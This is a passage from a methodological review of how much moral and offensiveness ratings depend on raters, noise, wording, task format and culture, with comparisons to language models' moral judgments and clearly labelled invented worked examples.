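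A more flexible test also found little benefit from demographics. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) started with models that predict how individual annotators label toxic content. They added layers that let the models treat each demographic group differently, but predictions did not improve significantly. The starting models could already learn from each annotator's own labels, so the result shows only that demographics added little to that information. Demographics might still help predict the labels of a new annotator.

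Language models have had similar difficulty using demographic profiles. Hu and Collier gave several models each rater's profile and asked them to predict that rater's labels. The profiles improved predictions only slightly on average. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, explained less of the variance with the profiles than without them on three of four datasets.

The ecological fallacy, named in the title of Orlikowski and colleagues' paper, is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group's average is true of its members. Group averages can differ reliably even when knowing a person's group barely helps predict that person's score. Suppose (again invented) that older raters score an act 0.3 points more harshly on average than younger raters on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. With 1,000 raters in each group, the standard error of the difference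 is 0.07, so the difference is more than four times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

Age nevertheless explains only 1% of the variance between raters. A randomly chosen older rater would be harsher than a randomly chosen younger one only about 56% of the time. Collecting more data makes the estimate of the group difference more precise but doesn't reduce the overlap between the groups.

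A small difference between groups can still shift a dataset's average label. If the project in this example recruited only older raters, its average label would be about 0.15 points higher than with equal numbers from both groups, and adding more older raters would not correct this. Balancing demographics in recruitment can therefore be worthwhile even when they don't help predict an individual's answer. Differences between countries raise the same issue on a larger scale.

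No description of a rater can predict momentary noise, either. If noise makes up a third of the disagreement, even complete knowledge of everyone's lasting views would explain only two-thirds of it. Hu and Collier suggest that personality, moral and political beliefs, and life experiences may account for some of the disagreement that demographics don't explain, but most datasets don't include them.

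### Comparison with taste in voices and faces

Researchers who study taste have used the same methods to measure how much judgments of beauty depend on the person judging. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, had 62 people in Germany rate how much they liked 330 recordings of 22 Brazilian singers. The recordings included lullabies, pop songs, opera and two styles of speech. Everyone rated all the recordings again within two weeks, so the analysis could separate private taste from noise.

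Bruder and colleagues calculated the "beholder index", the share of stable variance that comes from private taste. With recordings in place of scenarios, one version is

private share = σ²_sr / (σ²_s + σ²_sr)

This version leaves out rater severity, which here means liking everything more or less than others do. The private share ranged from 59% for speech directed at infants to 75% for speech directed at adults. Another version counts severity as private taste by adding σ²_r to the numerator and denominator, which raises the range to 80–90%. Bruder and colleagues note that the choice between the two versions is controversial. The reason is the same one that makes severity hard to interpret in moral ratings.

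The version that includes severity also allows a rough comparison with moral judgments. The moral rows below assume that noise makes up 26% to 42% of the disagreement between raters, the range found in the dilemma and kidney studies.

| What people judged | Private share of stable variance, including severity |
|---|---|
| Acceptability of everyday acts, NLPositionality | 36–42% |
| Acceptability of everyday acts, Social-Chem-101 | 54–59% |
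| Moral dilemmas, Contextual MoralChoice | 67–72% |
| Singing and speaking voices | 80–90% |

On these estimates, people agree more in their moral judgments than in their taste in voices, and more about everyday acts than about dilemmas. This order depends partly on what researchers included. The singers were all highly trained, and including people who can't hold a tune would probably have increased agreement. If everyday moral ratings are noisier than the dilemma and kidney answers, the private shares in the first two rows should be lower.

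Ratings of facial attractiveness are a middle case. Bruder and colleagues cite Hönekopp's finding that about half of the stable variance in these ratings was shared. Earlier research had presented attractiveness as something people largely agree on, but it had focused on average ratings, which hide private taste just as majority labels hide minority moral views.

How much ratings depend on the rater varies with the type of judgment, even when people judge the same kind of object. In *The unique contributions of perceiver and target characteristics* (2017), Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues found that first impressions of character from faces, such as dominance, depended more on the rater than impressions of appearance, such as youthful attractiveness, did. Ratings of ambiguous traits, such as creativity, also depended more on the rater. A moral dataset that asks whether someone is a good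 person may therefore contain more rater variance than one that asks whether a particular act was wrong, even if both use the same stories.

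## How much comes from wording and question format

Replacing one moral word with another, such as "wrong" with "inappropriate", usually changes people's average ratings only slightly. Changing the task, for instance from rating acts separately to comparing them, can reverse which act people judge worse. To measure either effect, researchers must first decide which versions count as the same scenario or the same question.

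### Which rewrites keep the moral content the same

The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to whether the meaning changes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had people rate cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" and, in another version, "to shave him". The one-letter change raised the average rating from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). A paraphrase could replace every word and leave the rating unchanged.

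Researchers can't use the ratings themselves to decide, either. If a project discards every rewrite that changes people's answers, it will find no wording effect, because it has removed the evidence. Someone has to judge equivalence from the content:

1. A writer produces several variants of each scenario.
2. At least two other people, who don't rate the scenarios, compare each variant with the original. They check whether either version states or implies something about the act, the motive, the consequences or the people involved that the other does not.
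3. The project drops any variant that either judge rejects and reports how many it dropped.
4. The analyst treats wording as nested in scenario.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what language models choose to protect first, used a similar rule. It excluded a rewrite if either of two judges rejected it on any criterion. It did not repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had two reviewers check 100 altered Reddit dilemmas. Both reviewers found the core conflict intact in all 100, and 94% passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural phrasing.

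Some rewrites are borderline cases of rewording. "Telling a friend a comforting lie" and "deceiving a friend to spare their feelings" describe the same act and motive, but "deceiving" already sounds like a criticism. A developer whose users might describe the act either way should keep both versions, because the label has to hold for both. A researcher studying what people think of the act itself has reason to leave out the "deceiving" version. A project can serve both purposes by marking such variants as loaded and estimating the wording component with and without them. The altered dilemmas in Contextual MoralChoice are more clearly not rewordings, because they add or change morally relevant facts.

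### Three kinds of wording effect

A change of wording can affect all scenarios equally, some scenarios more than others, or affect raters differently. In the invented example below, two raters score two acts under one version of a question and then another.

| Kind of effect | Comforting lie, first rater | Comforting lie, second rater | Leaving a party, first rater | Leaving a party, second rater |
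|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all scenarios | 3 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
| Specific to one scenario | 3 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| Different between raters | 3 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 2 |

A shared effect does not change the ranking of scenarios if every scenario gets the same version, but it distorts the ranking if a project uses different versions for different scenarios. A scenario-specific effect changes the ranking even when every scenario gets the same version. An effect that differs between raters may not show in the averages. In the last row, both raters changed both answers, but each scenario's average stayed the same.

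The two-session design described earlier, which keeps the wording for some scenarios and switches it for others, also works for paraphrases. If ratings don't drift between sessions, then

half the average squared change, same wording = σ²_e

half the average squared change, different wording = σ²_e + σ²_w:s + σ²_rw:s

where σ²_w:s is the effect of a wording on people in general and σ²_rw:s is the part that differs between raters. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the first figure is 1.0 and the second is 1.4. Wording then contributes 0.4. If the average ratings of the two wordings, over many raters, give 0.15 for σ²_w:s, the other 0.25 differs from rater to rater.

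The last component is easy to mistake for noise because both can lead a person to give different answers to what seems to be the same question. Knobe (2025) argues in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that people who answer differently under two descriptions may hold two stable, contradictory intuitions. If so, they would give the same pair of answers a month later. The design above can test this because it measures how often answers change when the wording stays the same.

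### Words and frames

O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked 740 people in the United States about 15 acts, such as diverting a runaway train toward one person to save several others. Each person used a nine-point scale to agree or disagree that the acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and saw only one of these words. Half of the people saw "morally" before the word.

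The average rating across all the acts was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The choice of word explained about 2% of the variance in people's average ratings and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, less than 1% of the variance in single ratings.

The effect of the word also depended on the act. For disgusting but harmless eating habits, ratings averaged 3.41 with "forbidden" and 4.00 with "wrong". For victimless offenses such as incest, they averaged 6.17 with either word. O'Hara and colleagues found no effect on judgments of deceit. In the groups of acts where they did find an effect, the word made judgments stronger or weaker but didn't move them across the midpoint. They concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different moral terms.

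The order of the scenarios affected ratings more than the choice of word did. Ratings of three runaway-train dilemmas averaged 3.73 when the mildest came first and 4.90 when it came last. A project that tests wordings should randomize the order, because otherwise an order effect could look like a wording effect.

*It’s not right but it’s permitted* describes the evidence on whether moral terms are interchangeable as mixed. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that wording and order sometimes influenced answers to dilemmas, but that the effects were not always large. A small effect in one set of scenarios therefore does not guarantee a small effect in another.

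Describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses is by far the type of rewording psychologists have studied most. In the best-known example, a disease threatened 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were numerically the same, but 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second.

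*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 such experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each frame to a different group, the groups' judgments differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the difference to 0.22. If half the raters see each frame, a difference of 0.50 accounts for about 6% of the variance in ratings of a scenario, and a difference of 0.22 for about 1%.

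Even these frames may not be fully equivalent. Someone could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The two groups would then be answering different questions. McDonald and colleagues required the expected outcomes to match but acknowledge that critics dispute whether the frames convey the same information.

Using expert raters would probably not solve the problem of framing and order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise did not appear to reduce these effects in the types of scenarios they tested.

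### Why group averages can hide individual changes

When different people see each frame, nobody can tell how many would have changed their answer under the other one. In the disease example, the share choosing the certain option differs by 50 percentage points between the two groups. The share of people who would switch could be anywhere from 50%, if everyone who chose certainty under the loss frame would also have chosen it under the gain frame, to 94%, if none of them would have.

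McDonald and colleagues criticize an earlier review for subtracting one group's percentage from the other's and concluding that framing leaves about 80% of people's intuitions unchanged. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other approve of an act, anywhere from 20% to 100% of people could change their answer depending on the framing.

For the same reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argued in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to show both versions to the same people. They did this for four types of moral framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

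When the same people judge both versions of a case, their ratings can also differ because of occasion noise. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a study of moral inconsistency, 1,313 people each judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. On a six-point scale, 62% of the pairs received two different ratings, and the average gap across all pairs was about one point. Some of this difference may reflect occasion noise rather than presentation, since 49% of ratings in the dilemma study described in the previous section changed after a week even though the text was identical. The two studies differ in their cases, scales and timing, so subtracting one percentage from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of presentation. To do that, a study would need some participants to judge the same case twice.

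The study then let people answer again. Those who saw the two cases on one screen reduced their inconsistency by 38% on average, compared with 23% for those who saw them separately. Side-by-side presentation helps show what people think on reflection. But a project measuring how much a single label depends on its wording should keep the variants apart, since raters who see both can adjust their answers to match.

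### Ratings, choices and matching

The type of task can matter much more than word choice. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 participants and found three reversals in judgments of sacrificial dilemmas. Participants compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few.

*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, a 2023 conference poster from the same project, gives figures for several of the comparisons. When separate groups rated the two kinds of killing, they rated the direct killing clearly worse (0.13, compared with 1.32 for the indirect killing, where higher means more right). When one group rated both on the same page, it rated the direct killing slightly better, at 0.59 to 0.50. Almost all of the change comes from the disappearance of the original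 1.19-point gap, since the reversed gap is only 0.09 points.

The difference between tasks was larger with matching, in which participants filled in how many lives saved would make the two killings equally right. For example, someone might answer that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to equal an indirect killing that saves five. This answer implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is better than the indirect one.

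In one study, 134 students did the matching task and a choice or rating task about two weeks apart. They favored the direct killing in 86% of pairs when matching but in 53% when choosing or rating. Switching tasks therefore changed at least a third of the answers on average, and more if some people switched in the opposite direction. Noise alone is unlikely to shift answers so far in one direction. But matching assumes that some number would balance the two acts, so people who reject such trade-offs may have given numbers that don't reflect their view.

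Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found a similar pattern when 500 people compared treatments. Participants prioritized effectiveness over quality of life more when matching than when choosing or rating.

Moral judgment datasets mix ratings of single acts with comparisons between two acts, sometimes within one collection, as Scruples does. A model trained on ratings and tested on comparisons may get some answers "wrong" only because people answer the two tasks differently. A dataset should record the task along with the exact question.

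### Models that miss a change of meaning

A model that gives every version of a scenario the same score has no wording component, but it might be insensitive to meaning. Researchers therefore need to test both whether a model's answers stay the same when only the wording changes and whether they change when the meaning does. Schröder and colleagues tested the second.

Schröder and colleagues started from a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. They took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each to alter the meaning. For example, a campaign to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became one to release "rightfully" convicted prisoners. The analysis included 374 Americans, who rated either the original or the altered versions. Four models rated both, including Centaur, a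 version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, altered | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35. GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from 3.86 to 3.81.

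The models could have reached their high correlations with people's ratings on the original scenarios by telling good acts from bad ones, without ranking the acts within either group. People's average ratings form two groups, with 16 acts between 2.4 and 3.4 and 14 between −3.5 and −1.9. A rule that gave +1 to every act in the first group and −1 to every act in the second would have a correlation of 0.99 with those averages.

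People's ratings of the original and altered scenarios had a correlation of 0.54, so a model that ignored the alterations and repeated the original human ratings would get the same correlation on the altered scenarios. GPT-4o-mini did about as well as this baseline, GPT-3.5 did worse, and Llama and Centaur did a little better. But with only 30 scenarios, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.36 to 0.81, which includes the baseline.

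Some altered scenarios were strange, such as closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in, and people disagreed more about the altered versions than about most of the originals. All four models also date from 2024 or earlier. The results show that a model can achieve a high correlation on familiar scenarios while failing to follow meaning, but they don't show that current models still fail in this way.

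### Models' sensitivity to rewording and format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether models' verdicts on a dilemma change when its presentation changes but the moral conflict stays the same. They gave 2,939 Reddit dilemmas, along with many altered versions, to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

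Surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing one sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what noise would produce, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of unaltered dilemmas. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. These versions were either in the third person or in the first person with the forum's own language removed and "Am I at fault?" as the ending.

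Changing a story's point of view may also change its moral content. A story about "the main person" reads like a neutral report, whereas readers may suspect a first-person narrator of leaving things out. If people also judge the two versions differently, a model that does so is following human judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not collect human verdicts on the rewritten versions, so the 24.3% measures how sensitive the models are but not whether they are too sensitive.

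The format of the request also mattered. Two structured formats, one asking for the explanation before the verdict and one placing the instructions in a separate system message, produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. With a third format that gave no instructions, all three produced the same verdict in 35.7% of cases. Some of that drop may come from how the third format's free-form answers were sorted into verdicts. Another model did the sorting, and two people who did the same task agreed on only 66.1% of a sample chosen to include many ambiguous answers.

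These figures don't establish that format matters more than point of view, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that it does. The format test used a sample with equal numbers of the four verdicts, and verdicts were most likely to flip on dilemmas in which no one was at fault. A sample with the usual mix of verdicts might have shown more agreement.

Newer models seem stable when only the phrasing changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Each model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, with and without extended reasoning. But with only ten pairs, one changed verdict is compatible with a true rate of change anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Turning on extended reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of each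 model's verdicts on the full set of 100 scenarios, so an evaluation should record that setting too.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* used many more paraphrases. Its prompts asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as a watercolor painting or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Across 262 pairs of original and reworded prompts, none of the four models showed a reliable change in how often it put the living creature first. This result rules out a large shared effect, but some rewordings may have raised the rate while others lowered it, because opposite changes cancel out in an average, as they do with human raters.

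### Reporting a model's wording component beside the human one

To compare a model with people, a project should give both the same scenarios, approved variants and question versions. It should also run the model several times on each variant to separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

The invented table below reports each effect as a standard deviation in points on a seven-point scale.

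| Source | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, effect on people in general | 0.3 | – |
| Wording, differences between raters | 0.5 | – |
| Wording, total for one rater or one model | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Repeating the same wording | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The total for one rater is the square root of the summed variances, √(0.3² + 0.5²) = √0.34 ≈ 0.58. The model is slightly less sensitive to wording than a typical individual but more sensitive than the average of many people, because individual reactions mostly cancel out in the average. If the model is supposed to reproduce the population's average judgment, the comparison with the average is the relevant one.

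Shares of variance would be misleading here. Wording accounts for 86% of the model's variation within a scenario but only 25% of one person's, even though wording has a smaller effect on the model in scale points. The model's share is larger because its answers are so consistent when the wording stays the same.

The project should also report whether the model's ratings move in the same direction as people's when the wording changes. If people rate "deceiving a friend" 0.5 points more harshly than "telling a comforting lie" and a model rates it 0.5 points more leniently, their wording components would be the same size, but their responses to the change would differ by a full point. A few items with altered meanings, reported separately, would show whether the ratings of a model with a small wording component still change when the meaning does.

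## How much comes from culture

People in different countries can disagree about moral scenarios in two ways. One country may judge everything more harshly than another, or the two may disagree about which acts are worse. A model with raters nested in countries has a term for each:

judgment = mean + scenario + country + scenario-by-country + rater + rater-by-scenario + noise

σ²(X) = σ²_s + σ²_c + σ²_sc + σ²_r:c + σ²_sr:c + σ²_e

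The country term measures how much harsher or more lenient a country's raters are overall. The scenario-by-country term measures how far their judgments depart from that level on one scenario. Rater severity and stable personal views are now measured relative to the rater's own country rather than to all raters.

The scenario-by-country component usually matters more for a dataset than the country component. A project that recruited in an unusually harsh country can lower all its ratings by the same amount, but if the country ranks scenarios unusually, the project needs new ratings from elsewhere. Yes/no labels are an exception because raters in a harsher country call more acts "wrong", so the country component alone can change the majority label.

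### The share of variance between countries

*Cross-national agreement on disability weights*, from the European Disability Weights Project, reports almost exactly this set of components, though it is not about moral scenarios. Panels of people in several European countries judged how bad it is to live with various diseases, using three kinds of question. On a visual scale, they marked a point between the best and worst health. In a time trade-off, they said how much of their life they would give up to be healthy. In a person trade-off, they weighed numbers of people in different states of health against each other. The table covers the nine disease stages judged in all three ways.

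| Source of variance | Visual scale | Time trade-off | Person trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 65.4% | 61.2% | 36.7% |
| Country | 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Disease-by-country | 1.8% | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| People and panels within countries | 5.4% | 10.5% | 19.1% |
| Everything else | 27.3% | 25.3% | 33.5% |

The person trade-off is the closest of the three to a moral judgment, and it has the largest country components. These components together make up about 11% of the variance, or 17% of the disagreement about a given disease, so most of the disagreement is between people in the same country.

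Research on general values supports the same conclusion. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three sets of surveys covering 67, 19 and 62 countries, with about 169,000 respondents in total. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity values seemed to be shared within countries but not between them.

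However, countries that value honesty equally can still disagree about scenarios, such as whether a comforting lie violates it. The country component is also probably larger in a dataset with many stories about sex and religion than in one about money. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) compared 243 variables among 147,260 people in 88 countries and found that religious values and sexuality varied significantly across cultures, unlike economic values.

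### Why a small component can reverse majorities

These figures suggest that most variance lies within countries, so nationality, like age or gender, is of limited help in predicting one person's answer. Culture still matters for majority labels and averages, because averaging over many raters from one country removes their personal differences but leaves the difference between that country and others.

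In an invented example, ratings on a seven-point scale have a total variance of 4.0. Differences between scenarios account for 1.8 (45%), scenario-by-country differences for 0.2 (5%), and differences within countries, including noise, for 2.0 (50%). No country is harsher overall. With 100 raters per country, the within-country part adds only 2.0/100 = 0.02 to the variance of a country's average rating for a scenario, while the scenario-by-country part still adds 0.2, ten times as much.

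The standard deviation of the scenario-by-country effect is √0.2 ≈ 0.45 points. The table shows the share of raters who would score an act above the midpoint of 4 if ratings were continuous and normally distributed.

| Worldwide average for the act | Country one standard deviation harsher on it | Country one standard deviation more lenient on it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 38% |
| 6 | 96% | 86% |

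Most people in one country call the contested act wrong and most in the other do not, while most people in both countries call the act that averages 6 wrong.

If the scenarios' worldwide averages are normally distributed around the midpoint, two countries would have opposite majorities on about 14% of scenarios. The rate would be about 40% for scenarios averaging within half a point of the midpoint and 4% for the rest. A dataset that filtered out contested scenarios would therefore contain few of these reversals, even if the countries often disagreed on the scenarios it dropped.

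### Sacrificial dilemmas in many countries

Countries can rank a set of dilemmas identically and still have different majority judgments. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the answers of 70,000 people, at least 200 per country, to three dilemmas about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, a man can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one. In Footbridge, the man would have to push someone into its path to stop it.

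In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice the one person in Switch (81% on average across countries), then in Loop (72%), then in Footbridge (51%). Countries differed substantially and the Footbridge average is close to half, so the majority must favor pushing in some countries and oppose it in others. The shared ranking is also less impressive than one across a varied set of scenarios would be, because psychologists already knew that these three produce different answers.

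Awad and colleagues also looked at whether the gaps between dilemmas differ by country. Differences due to sampling error should shrink as countries contribute more participants. Differences in the gap between Switch and Loop did shrink, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with larger samples. Awad and colleagues attribute this to strong cultural influences on Footbridge.

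Differences between countries in overall willingness to sacrifice could explain part of this. A shift on the latent scale that raises 51% to 74% would raise 72% only to 87%, so the gap between the two dilemmas would narrow from 21 points to 13 without any special reaction to Footbridge. Fitting a logistic model to the published data, with separate terms for country and the dilemma-by-country interaction, could test this.

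In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated trolley experiments in 45 countries, varying whether the person acting uses physical force and whether that person intends the victim's death as a means of saving the others. Physical force affected judgments in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the Western group, its effect also depended on intention. In the other two groups, the evidence on this interaction was inconclusive and changed with the rules for excluding participants, so it doesn't establish a cultural difference. They also found no strong association between dilemma judgments and how individualist or collectivist people were.

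The groups of countries come from the Moral Machine, the driverless-car website described at the start. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) estimated nine preferences for each of 130 countries, such as how much more often people spare the young than the old. Because people chose between two groups of victims, a general tendency to judge more harshly could not affect their answers. Differences between countries in these preferences therefore resemble the scenario-by-country component.

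They then standardized the nine preferences and grouped countries with similar profiles. This gave a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women.

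The clusters show which countries resemble each other, but not how much of the disagreement lies between countries. Standardizing gives every preference equal weight, whether countries differ on it slightly or widely, and this kind of clustering produces groups even when countries vary gradually. Some countries also had little data. The smallest sample had 101 respondents, and each session included only two dilemmas focused on age. If each respondent completed one session, the standard error for that country's age preference would be about six or seven percentage points.

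Still, the clusters broadly match an independent map of cultural values, which would not happen by chance. Countries more culturally distant from the United States also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine preferences, with a correlation of 0.49.

### Offensiveness ratings in eight regions

The three-dilemma study and the Moral Machine used life-and-death choices that few people ever face. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) used a more typical kind of AI training label, ratings of how offensive social media comments are. Its 4,309 participants, from 21 countries in eight regions, each rated 40 of about 4,550 English-language comments and then completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. Davani and colleagues used the questionnaire to sort participants into six groups with similar moral outlooks.

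The comparison between the regional groups and the moral ones used the ratio of agreement within a group to the group's agreement with people outside it. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

| | Eight regions | Six moral-outlook groups |
|---|---|---|
| Range of ratios | 1.00 to 1.36 | 0.75 to 1.46 |
| Groups significantly above 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Agreement within groups | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.18 |
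| Agreement with outsiders | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

Region divided raters more consistently than moral values did, although the most distinctive group was one defined by its moral values. But sharing a region raised agreement only slightly in absolute terms. Raters in sub-Saharan Africa, the most distinctive region, agreed with each other at 0.14 and with outsiders at 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Davani and colleagues chose half the comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them, which helps explain the low figures.

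The moral groups may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. One group agreed the most with all six kinds of statements, and another agreed the least with most of them. Some members of these groups may tend to agree, or avoid agreeing, with a statement whatever it says.

Davani and colleagues also list comments that the majority in four regions found offensive and the majority in the other four did not. These may not be real reversals like those in the invented example, because each comment was guaranteed only three raters per region. If exactly half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, and three people per region rated it, the majorities in the eight regions would split four to four 27% of the time. Picking the most divided comments out of thousands would therefore turn up many such splits even if regions didn't differ. Someone who wants to demonstrate a reversal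 should have a new sample of perhaps 100 people per region rate the suspected comments.

Newer moral datasets cover more languages, but that does not always make countries comparable. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) assembled 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark, each with human verdicts from its original source. The Reddit users and Chinese raters judged different dilemmas, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether a difference comes from the populations or the dilemmas.

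### Language and translation

Even when people in different countries judge the same scenarios, a difference in their answers may come from language. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of language in AI models by giving the same model the same story in English and Chinese. Changing the story's language shifted the rate of harsh verdicts by 3.5 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the model's written reasoning shifted it by 7.2.

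The equivalent test for people is to randomly assign bilinguals from one country to a language. Some earlier experiments of this kind found a "foreign-language effect", in which people more often accept harming one person to help several when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) tried to replicate the effect with German speakers who read dilemmas in German or English. The first experiment had 64 participants and the second 505.

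Neither experiment found the effect overall. In the first, 4% of the English group and 17% of the German group would push the man off the footbridge, which is the opposite of the prediction, though the difference was not significant. In the second, the figures were 24% and 19%. Only one dilemma, about torturing a suspect to find kidnapped children, showed the expected effect (72% in English and 54% in German), and the difference barely reached significance.

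These results make it unlikely that reading English instead of German has a large effect on moral judgments. They don't rule out a moderate effect, because only 124 people in the second experiment judged the standard versions of the dilemmas. For the footbridge dilemma, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 points in one direction to 20 in the other.

The result may also not extend to less similar languages. Nadarevic and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Circi and colleagues that estimated the effect at 0.06 standard deviations for similar languages, such as English and German, and 0.30 for dissimilar ones. In the invented example above, a typical difference between two countries on one scenario is about 0.45 within-country standard deviations, so an effect of 0.30 would be two-thirds as large. This matters particularly for D3CODE, where many raters read comments in a foreign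 language.

Translating the scenarios avoids that problem but can change their meaning or tone. For the three-dilemma study, the team had the text translated into nine other languages and then back into English. Back-translation catches changed facts more easily than changes in tone, such as a word for "wrong" that sounds harsher than the English one. Randomly assigning bilingual raters to the original or the translation can reveal such differences, and comprehension questions can show whether people understood the scenario.

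Language is unlikely to explain the Moral Machine clusters. The clusters reappeared among participants who saw only the drawings because they never opened the written descriptions. Spain also fell in the Western cluster near Portugal, not with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

Asking raters whether they understood is less reliable. In D3CODE, raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. English fluency can hardly explain this, but people may differ in how willing they are to admit confusion.

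### Response scales, samples and measurement invariance

People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. Suppose raters in one country give three acts average scores of 2, 4 and 6, while raters in another give them 1, 4 and 7. Both groups may hold the same views, but the second may use the ends of the scale more freely. The model would still estimate a scenario-by-country component, because the difference between the two countries' scores changes from act to act.

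An analyst can check whether the countries rank the acts in the same order, or avoid rating scales by asking raters which of two acts is worse. Subtracting each rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation also removes differences in scale use, but it removes any real differences in strictness or conviction as well. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response style as an explanation for their results on values, but that finding may not hold for ratings of scenarios.

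Differences between countries may not be cultural if a study recruits different kinds of people in each country. Of the roughly 20,000 participants in the three-dilemma study who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. If every country's sample were skewed to the same degree, the comparison could still be fair, though it would apply only to such people. But if one country's sample were much younger than another's, a difference caused by age could be mistaken for one caused by culture.

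Quotas can help make raters from different countries more comparable. D3CODE limited men and women to 60% each in every region and required at least 15% of raters to be 50 or older. But it also required fluent English, which excludes few people in the United States and most people in many other countries. Analysts can compare raters of the same age, gender and education across countries, though this can't correct for unrecorded characteristics.

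Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing in every country. Researchers usually test it for a set of questions intended to measure one trait. If the trait is general strictness, the model for one scenario is

score = intercept + loading × strictness + error

The loading is how strongly the score depends on strictness, and the intercept is the score expected from a person at zero on the strictness scale. If loadings are equal across countries, researchers can compare how strictness relates to other things in each country. To compare the countries' average strictness, they also need equal intercepts. Otherwise, equally strict people in two countries would give the same act different scores.

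When the loadings are equal, a scenario-by-country component consists of unequal intercepts. The statistics therefore can't show whether raters in two countries disagree morally about the same act or imagine different acts. For example, raters may expect "reporting a relative to the police" to lead to a fair trial in one country and a beating in another. Asking raters what they think would happen next, or specifying it in the scenario, would help distinguish the two explanations.

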